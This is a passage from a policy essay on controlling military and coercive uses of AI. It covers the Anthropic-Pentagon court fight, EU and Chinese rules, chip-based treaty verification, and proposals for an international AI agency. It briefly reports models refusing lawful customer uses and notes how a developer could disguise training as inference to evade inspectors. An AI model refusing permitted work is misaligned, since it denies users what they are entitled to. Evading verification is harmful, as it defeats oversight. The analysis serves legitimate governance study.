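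Much of the disagreement between the courts comes from the different wording of the two laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about motive, which the wording does not explain. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, while Lin found that the same officials, in the same week, had wanted to punish a critic.

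On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, as Law360 reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

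### Why the buyer and the maker stay connected

Both courts considered what Anthropic can do to a model after delivering it. Judge Lin found undisputed evidence that it can do nothing. Anthropic cannot alter the weights on a military system or shut the model down. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

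The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch. But it was concerned that Anthropic shapes Claude's conduct by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". An army that wants a current model has to keep accepting new versions from the maker, along with the maker's latest decisions about what the model should refuse.

This is the majority's best argument, and it applies well beyond Anthropic. A contract can permit the buyer every lawful use, but the model may still refuse some of them, as the commercial Claude did at the CDC. Testing would reveal many refusals, but no set of tests can cover every situation a military might face. Judge Katsas raised this worry at the May hearing, saying the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic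 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

But the same worry applies to every company that trains a model and sells it to the Pentagon, including those that accept its terms. If the danger lies in the maker's control over training, a signed promise of "any lawful use" does little to reduce that danger. The majority could reply that a company that openly refuses certain uses is more likely to train its models to refuse them. That is plausible, but a company that hid its intentions would be more dangerous, and the majority's test would not identify it.

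The Pentagon could reduce its dependence on AI makers by retraining models itself. To upgrade military AI systems, it needs contractors to grant it the legal rights to change them "with or without their participation", according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring such rights. A government with the weights, the rights and enough skilled staff could remove a model's refusals without asking anyone, and the maker would then have no practical way to limit coercive use.

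The United States had similar leverage over Taiwan because it supplied fuel for Taiwan's reactors. An AI supplier has less leverage at first, because the customer can keep using a delivered model indefinitely, even after the supplier ends support. That leverage grows as better models appear, but only if the customer cannot get them elsewhere.

### The argument over who should decide

The government's best case begins with accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces, and courts can enforce many of them. Anthropic's executives are not elected, so if the company can decide which lawful operations its product may serve, it gains some control over the use of force without answering to the public for it. In an April post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche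 wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

The need for reliability in combat strengthens this case. A commander who has built a plan around a model needs to know it will work, and cannot wait for the supplier to respond. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business. But Thayer thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

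Anthropic's strongest argument is that a manufacturer may refuse to sell a product for a job it considers unsafe, and often knows more than the buyer about how the product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based the proposed limits on its understanding of its models and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducted operations. The limits banned two broad categories of use that both sides knew in advance, and Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular mission.

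"Lawful" is also a loose limit in the two areas Anthropic cared about. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not prohibit autonomous weapons. American agencies can buy large amounts of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties organisations, argued in the D.C. Circuit that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States when agencies apply AI to this data. The government, which wants to use the model, also has the most influence over what counts as lawful.

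The two sides' positions conflict less than their public quarrel suggested. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Judge Lin described that freedom as undisputed. The government has a strong case for refusing to let a company approve missions one by one, and the talk of calling for exceptions gave it some reason to worry. Its case for treating a published restriction as a security threat is weaker, because it could have ended the contract and bought a different model. Winning every appeal would secure Anthropic's right to refuse a customer, but the customer could still get the forbidden use from another supplier.

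### What the rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns it did. Google was already supplying GenAI.mil, and in February Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's January directive is meant to put the same wording into every later contract.

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but said the Pentagon would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically. To support these limits, OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it said within days that it had added an explicit ban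 on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

On paper, these limits resemble the two that Anthropic had refused to give up. But the agreement ties them largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, so the ban on directing autonomous weapons applies where law or policy already requires human control. In an internal memorandum that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. OpenAI's control of the cloud service could be a stronger check than Anthropic's contract, because OpenAI can change or withdraw a model on its own servers and Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would use that power against the Pentagon, particularly after what happened to Anthropic.

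Nuclear suppliers dealt with the same kind of competition by agreeing on common export guidelines. AI companies have no such agreement on military use, although some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### European law and the military exclusion

Legislators can impose the same conditions on every supplier. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest attempt so far. It regulates AI systems largely by use. It bans a few practices, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and imposes strict duties for uses such as hiring and policing. But Article 2 excludes systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a public body or a private company. National security remains the responsibility of member states,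 which did not want the EU to regulate their armies and intelligence services.

The word "exclusively" causes difficulty for a general-purpose model. The Act's introductory text works through the main possibilities.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company supplies a system only for military use | No |
| An army starts using a civilian system for defence | Not to the army's use |
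| A police force starts using a military system for law enforcement | Yes, to the police use |
| A company sells one system for both civilian and military use | Yes, to the company and the civilian uses, but not to the military use |

Suppose a company sells the same model to a hospital, a police force and an intelligence service. Under the EU AI Act, the company has to meet the requirements for general-purpose models, which include technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, tests for serious risks. The hospital and the police force have duties that depend on how they use the model. The intelligence service has no duties under the Act when it uses the model for national security. If it asks the model to identify the organisers of a protest for that purpose, the Act doesn't apply, though it would cover the police making the same request.

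The main European statute on AI thus regulates the shared model but excludes many of the uses most likely to be coercive, so it does little to separate civilian from coercive uses by governments. National laws and human rights treaties still apply to the excluded uses. The exclusion also depends on the purpose that the user declares, and an intelligence service can usually keep the evidence of its real purpose secret.

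### Civil-military fusion in China

American and European rules assume that outsiders can tell a military user from a civilian one, but the Chinese government has set out to make the two work more closely together. Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015. Officials encourage private companies and universities to work for the armed forces, and try to move military research into civilian industry. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. Anthropic beat the American government in court in San Francisco, but a Chinese company that refused to help its own government would have little chance of doing the same.

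In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024 to identify its suppliers. The top winners were traditional state-owned arms companies and institutes, but many winners were younger firms with no declared state ownership, and civilian universities won contracts too. A foreign company that checked such a firm's ownership would have found no sign that it supplied the military. The notices include only what the military chose to publish.

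Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials often made the opposite mistake, describing fusion as more complete than it was when many barriers between Chinese companies and the armed forces were still in place. A government that treats every Chinese technology firm as part of the military will cut off much civilian trade and research.

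The United States made a mistake of this kind with Xiaomi, which is best known for its phones. The Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company in January 2021, partly because it was investing in AI and fast mobile networks and partly because a government ministry had given its founder an award. Military suppliers and phone makers both do AI research, so that research did little to distinguish them. A federal judge found the Pentagon's evidence too weak and blocked the listing in March, and the Pentagon dropped it in May.

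Military-civil fusion is a matter of degree, and the American government also wants its armed forces to use the best commercial models. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have forced a private company to serve the military on the government's terms. The clearest difference is that Anthropic could refuse in public, sue, and stay in business while the courts considered the case.

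### Why listing facilities works better for reactors

India chose which of its reactors to call civilian, but foreign inspectors could then visit those reactors and count their fuel. India could not secretly reclassify a large reactor, or take plutonium from a civilian one without creating a discrepancy in the fuel records.

A list for AI might name companies, data centres or models. A list of companies would fail where one firm serves both hospitals and armies, as most of the leading developers now do. A list of data centres has the same problem if a cloud provider runs civilian and military work in one building. A list of models looks more promising, because Claude Gov and the commercial Claude are different products and an inspector could check which one an agency had bought. But the purchase records would not show whether the agency had broken the rules, which it could do with either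 product.

To find out how a government used an AI model, an inspector would have to read officials' prompts and see what they did with the answers. These records contain military plans and intelligence, which governments guard more closely than almost anything else. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, can measure the fuel in a reactor without learning what the electricity is for. The Pentagon did not let Anthropic see the prompts even though Anthropic had built Claude Gov, held a Top Secret clearance and had a contract that banned two specific uses.

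## Counting chips and inspecting AI developers

Checking officials' prompts would expose too many secrets, so researchers have looked for something outsiders could inspect that would expose fewer. Most of their proposals start with compute, the chips and computing time developers use to train and run models. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them without reading anyone's messages.

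### Why chips resemble fissile material

The consultants of 1946 built their plan on uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it. Specialised chips could play a similar role for AI, since training a leading model currently requires a very large number of them and only a few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how narrow the supply chain is. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used in production. Inspectors at a small number of factories could record nearly every new AI chip and follow it to a data centre.

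Epoch AI publishes detailed estimates of where AI chips are. It counts them in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's speed with that of Nvidia's H100, and rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold a year in 2023. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

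The largest AI data centers are hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. xAI's Colossus 2 came second with 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects about one in five of these power estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. It estimates New Carlisle's capital cost at $35 billion.

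Some laws already set thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

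A developer can estimate the total before training starts:

C = N × s × t

C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, s the useful operations each chip performs per second, and t the training time in seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach the European threshold in 29 days and the Californian one in about 290. Regulators can apply such a threshold without testing the model. But the threshold only determines which developers have extra duties, and a hospital's model and a spy agency's model can both exceed it.

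### What a chip count measures

A chip does the same arithmetic whatever it is used for. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The data centre went from serving one company to serving its competitor, and an inspector counting chips before and after would have found no difference. A single site can also run many jobs at once or be split among several customers.

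Much of the world's AI compute has little to do with the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Meta used much of its share to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. About half of Google's went to its cloud business, which rents computing to outside customers. A national total would include all of this, along with whatever the armed forces and intelligence agencies were running.

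Coercive uses can also be too small to detect. The ministry in the earlier example sorts 10 million messages a day for $1,000, a workload that would be barely noticeable at a site that cost $35 billion.

The amount of compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling as developers find better training methods and data. A writer at Epoch AI gives a best guess that the compute needed for training falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which is based on the cost of running models, finds that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the early development of superhuman AI, gives a much higher figure for training.

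If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the time until N₀ chips' worth of training needs only N chips is

t = ln(N₀ / N) / ln g

The table applies this to an ability that takes 100,000 chips to train today, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Years until 10,000 chips are enough | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
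| 2-fold | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The estimates differ widely because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and researchers have few comparable models. The Epoch AI writer also suspects that some of the gain appears only in very large training runs, in which case a group with few chips would benefit less than the table suggests. But such a group can train its model on the answers of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute.

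Uranium enrichment does not have this problem, because physics fixes the separative work needed for a kilogram of bomb material. An inspector who knows a plant's capacity can calculate the most it could produce, this year or in 20 years. A limit on chips would have to get tighter over time to restrain the same AI ability.

Chip controls are even weaker once a model has been trained, because anyone with a copy of its weights can run it on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. The price of a given level of performance on common tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber ability. Chip controls might therefore determine who gets a hacking ability first, but many others could download something similar within a year.

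A country's chip count is a rough measure of how capable a model it could train and how many copies it could run. The count is useful for assessing an ordinary military balance, but it does not measure how much of that capability the country uses for coercion.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verification of an AI treaty into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and monitoring known ones. They examined eight treaty and verification proposals and found that most of the effort had gone into monitoring known chips.

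A chip registry would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. An accurate registry could show that an army had bought chips, but not that it had rented them from a cloud company, or whether a defence ministry was using its chips for payroll or for targeting.

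Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling units that would look out of place on most buildings of its size. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those of a hotel or supermarket, and at 100, the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

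Electricity records have similar limits. A steady 10-megawatt load could be a data centre, but it could also be a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if the owner tried to hide them. Their 10,000 figure for unhidden sites comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, a developer who needs a conspicuous site today could use an inconspicuous one within a year or two. Neither satellite images nor power records would show what the owner was using the site for.

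### Controls on the chip and checks on its work

Engineers could build some controls into the chips. Proposed mechanisms would report a chip's location, count its operations, limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips, or stop it working unless the supplier renews a licence. Limits on data exchange could keep someone permitted to run small jobs from combining chips for a large training run. A licence would give the supplier some of the leverage that a foreign fuel supplier has over a reactor. In both cases the supplier would have to learn about a coercive use some other way before responding, because the chip cannot detect one.

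Many of these tools are not ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty are speculative or still require research, and that the mechanisms that governments could use now would contribute little to a treaty.

Other proposals would have inspectors check what the chips are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes registries in which a data centre records whether each job trains or runs a model, which model and project it belongs to, and how large it is. An operator could falsify such a registry, for example by splitting one large job into several small ones. A more detailed version would keep everything inspectors need to repeat a training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights. Inspectors might recognise from those records a model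 trained specifically to identify military targets, but they would learn much less from a general-purpose model's data, which covers almost every subject.

Inspectors could also attach their own instruments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that record a random sample of the data passing between parts of a cluster, and sensors that measure each chip's power use. Inspectors would compare the samples and power readings with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic so that both sides can check it later, even if neither trusts the other's processors.

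*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests the narrower idea that the electric current a chip draws can show what kind of work it is doing. The current was recorded on an Nvidia H200 during training, inference (running a finished model) and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings contained training disguised as inference, which is how a developer might try to cheat on a training ban. But even a perfect detector of this kind would only sort work into those categories. It could not distinguish a model answering a patient from one answering an intelligence officer, because both are inference.

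The network recordings come closer to showing what the AI is used for, since the traffic includes requests and answers. If inspectors could read it, they could often tell civilian from coercive use. But they would also see patients' questions, companies' plans and the armed forces' orders, so designers try to keep the content hidden from them. Stronger protection of the content leaves inspectors less able to determine its purpose.

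Auditors could instead check how a company divides its compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one option, which is to require that a set share, such as 70 percent, go to serving outside customers. This would slow the development of new models, but it would not separate civilian from coercive uses, since a hospital and a surveillance ministry would both count as outside customers.

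Some proposals cannot separate civilian from coercive uses, so they limit how capable AI may become. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting advances in dangerous capabilities while keeping today's AI applications. If inspectors could enforce this, nobody would gain a much stronger tool for coercion. But governments would keep their existing models, which can find software flaws and sort messages.

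### China's draft export controls

A government can also restrict model exports. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported that month. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, app or programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

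The draft therefore treats foreigners who hold restricted weights differently from those who only send requests. A foreign police force could still use the exempt channels for surveillance work unless the company or another rule stopped it.

### Why some technologies are easier to control by treaty

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed a general explanation for why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. An arms control agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but governments will reject it if inspections expose too many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call these the detection and disclosure problems and connect each to a property of the technology.

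Distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian use, determines how closely inspectors have to look. It depends on a technology's physical features, whether the military and civilian versions are developed differently, how users deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Warships are easy to distinguish from merchant ships because they have heavy guns and armour.

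Integration is how widely a technology is spread through a state's armed forces and economy. It tends to rise as the technology becomes cheaper and more widely useful, and it determines how much an inspector might see besides what they came to inspect. An inspector visiting a factory that makes parts for many kinds of drone could learn about weaknesses in drones that the treaty does not cover, as well as the factory's commercial secrets.

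The two properties give four predictions. Vaynman and Volpe tested them on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Some of the technologies changed over time, so the data contain 29 episodes.

| Technology | Predicted prospects for a treaty | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Best, with few detection or disclosure problems | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
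| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Modest: states need close inspection but can tolerate it | 6 | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Modest: states can watch from outside or restrict inspections | 16 | Warships |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | Worst: states need close inspection but cannot tolerate it | 5 | Space technology since 1970 |

Rockets are the clearest test because they moved from one group to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military was putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. American officials could tell them apart from a distance and stopped demanding inspections,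 and the two countries then agreed on limits.

Space technology, by contrast, became harder to separate into peaceful and military uses. Early satellites had limited and fairly obvious purposes, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without setting up inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and armed forces were using satellites for many purposes. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Negotiations failed in three rounds between 1978 and 1989. Worsening relations explain part of this failure, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that the first round had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that the same governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979.

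Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology as one whose civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish. In 1963 American intelligence judged the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme "scarcely distinguishable" from peaceful work. States still accepted close inspection because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity. An IAEA inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about the country's tanks, aircraft or army bases. When West German officials discussed the planned inspections with the United States in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology but raised no wider military concerns.

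Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart from outside, but inspectors inside can resolve much of the uncertainty by taking a swab or counting fuel. Inspection worked both because it gave clear evidence and because it exposed little else.

### The "dead zone" and AI

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone", and expect AI to fall into it. They argue that military AI systems will look like civilian ones, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings to tell the difference. Governments will refuse that access because AI will be part of so many weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour instead, which states can enforce by watching what others do, although they can respond only after the damage is done.

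Detection is even harder for general-purpose models than this argument assumes. Vaynman and Volpe expect any signs of a system's purpose to be in its code. But an inspector who fully understood a general-purpose model's weights would know what it could do without knowing what it would do next, because that depends on later instructions.

Vaynman and Volpe's data support the prediction about AI less directly than they support the theory as a whole, because the data include only weapons and weapon platforms. They left out components such as microprocessors, technologies that improve other weapons, support functions such as communications and code-breaking, and manufacturing methods. General-purpose AI most resembles these excluded technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe describe it as an enabling technology, so applying the theory to AI is an extrapolation.

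They argue that including the excluded technologies would have made their results look stronger, because most are hard to distinguish and widely used, and no treaty limits them. But they acknowledge that states had little to gain from limiting them. The lack of a treaty on electricity is weak evidence about AI if nobody wanted that treaty and many governments come to want one on AI.

The dead zone contains only five episodes: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The one major agreement among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Cyber weapons are the closest to AI, and states have failed to limit them, which supports the prediction. But five cases, each scored only as high or low, cannot show that a treaty is impossible.

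The extrapolation is more convincing for the use of AI than for its development. Many industries and armed forces use AI, but only a few companies train the leading models, at a limited number of very large sites. Training on that scale is fairly narrow in Vaynman and Volpe's sense. Inspecting only training might expose a company's methods without revealing where an army had deployed its models. A treaty limited to such inspections could therefore work somewhat like nuclear safeguards, although it would restrict models' capabilities rather than their uses.

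### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of an international agency modelled on the IAEA. He called for one at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In the *Financial Times* in July, he proposed an American-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules," as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

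Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman's forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to models and markets to make them comply. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers peaceful technology to states that give up the bomb. Nuclear inspectors can measure material to check whether states are keeping the treaty's main promise. Altman's forum could test a model before sharing it, but it would have to see a certified country's requests to find out whether the country later used the model to track dissidents.

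In a 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, pointed to the IAEA as a guide. By July 2026 he was instead proposing, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block a release, as the American aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. All three plans involve testing what a model can do before people use it. Such tests can find a dangerous ability, but they cannot predict which customers will use that ability against others.

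Altman and Hassabis also want the United States to lead, which other governments may not accept. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that China has called for an organisation open to all countries. Critics in the United States fear that complicated certification would protect the largest companies from smaller competitors.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (June 2025) rejects the comparison. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and has no scarce input, like plutonium or enriched uranium, that suppliers can withhold. It also argues that AI's strategic value grows gradually, whereas even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position. The article describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something others cannot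 get elsewhere. It recommends working through existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

The point about breadth is the strongest of these, and Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains why breadth matters for inspection. The point about inputs is only partly right. Chips are scarce for now, and the article acknowledges how few companies make them, but argues that smugglers have moved advanced chips to China, that Chinese companies may eventually catch up, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. These are good reasons to expect chip controls to weaken, but they do not show that the controls are useless in the meantime.

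Imperfect controls may even be more useful for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI's value grows gradually with the number of chips. If a single bomb makes most of the difference, a system that lets one through has largely failed. A restriction that some chips get past still reduces what a country can do, if having half as many chips means running half as many copies of a model. But this argument is about how much power a country has, and the restriction would reduce civilian uses along with coercive ones.

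Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more sympathetic to the nuclear example but point out that AI has no equivalent to the measurements used to verify a 1987 missile treaty. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which was allowed and looked the same from outside. They did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads, a measurement that experts on both sides could check. Methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to convince rival governments. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help develop better tools, and note that states can share information to build confidence before they agree on limits.

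Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reply that governments need not wait for new instruments. They propose that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work alongside staff, question them, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. AI companies already keep most of these records, and the inspectors could use AI to search them for possible violations.

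Inspections under this proposal could reveal more about purpose than any chip count. Choussat and Khoja note that inspectors could see which abilities a company was training for, such as coding or medical diagnosis, and permit some while forbidding others. Inspectors might catch a company training a model specifically to select targets or identify dissidents. They could not easily forbid hacking ability, because it grows with ordinary programming skill.

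Choussat and Khoja also answer the objection that inspectors would steal trade secrets. They argue that much of this information already leaks, because employees change jobs and publish research, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. This answer is reasonable for commercial secrets, although a company would lose more by handing over everything at once than by leaking some of it. It is less convincing for military secrets, because a Chinese inspector reading the internal messages of a company that supplies the Pentagon might learn what American officials had asked its models to do.

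If a government keeps those requests from the company, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov, inspectors would not find them there either. They could confirm from Anthropic's records that it had supplied the model, but not what officials did with it. An agency with the weights could also retrain the model at a site the inspectors never visited.

Choussat and Khoja cite as a precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspectors checked specific weapons at agreed places. Even so, during the talks on the 1987 treaty, officials on both sides worried that visitors would study other weapons and factories, so the treaty ended its inspections after a set period.

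## What follows for containing power derived from AI

Inspectors can count chips and AI companies can check their customers' identities, but neither measure reliably reveals what a government does with a general-purpose model. The consequences for power follow in steps, with much better evidence for the early steps than for the last one.

Suppliers can keep the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain because they can help a country generate electricity without giving it an enrichment or reprocessing plant. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable part that its supplier could withhold to prevent coercive uses while still allowing civilian ones. Suppliers can offer task-specific systems or filter out knowledge of pathogens, but they can't offer the same kind of bargain for the general models that most customers want.

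A supplier who shares civilian AI therefore also shares some means of coercion. The evidence for this is strong for surveillance and hacking but weaker for armed force. How much coercive power the recipient gains depends on what else it has.

Whoever leads in civilian AI also holds coercive potential, whether or not they wanted it. How much they hold depends on the size of their lead. A rival six months behind may still be able to defend itself, but a six-month gap will matter more if AI speeds up its own development. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At that rate, a six-month lead represents about as much progress as a one-year lead did before.

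The least certain step is from coercive potential to power that courts, voters and rival states can no longer check. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, so this step depends on how far AI can replace those people.

### Servers, chips or weights for a repressive government

Suppose a government that has jailed many of its critics asks for AI to help run its hospitals, schools and tax office. Foreign suppliers could give it access to a model on a company's servers, sell it chips, or hand over a model's weights.

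| Offer | What the government could do | What the supplier could see | What the supplier could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server access | Anything the filters let through | Requests and answers, unless the contract keeps them private | The whole service, at once |
| Chips | Run any open-weight model without filters, or train its own | The delivery, and perhaps the chips' location | Repairs, software updates and future deliveries |
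| Weights | Copy the model, remove its refusals and run it in secret | Nothing after delivery | Only later versions |

With server access, the interior ministry could sort private messages and disguise this as work for the tax office. The company might notice the volume or the content and close the account. But the ministry would keep the list of suspects it had already made, and could try again through a private firm.

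Chips would remove the company from the process. The ministry in the earlier example reads 10 million messages of 100 tokens a day, or about 11,600 tokens a second. If each chip can read 1,000 tokens a second, the ministry needs 12 chips, just over 1 percent of an order of 1,000 chips for the health service. The supplier could refuse to repair or replace them, but the existing chips would keep working for years.

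Handing over the weights would give the government the supplier's best model instead of an older open-weight one, though the government would still need some chips to run it. A supplier that later regretted the decision could only refuse to provide the next version.

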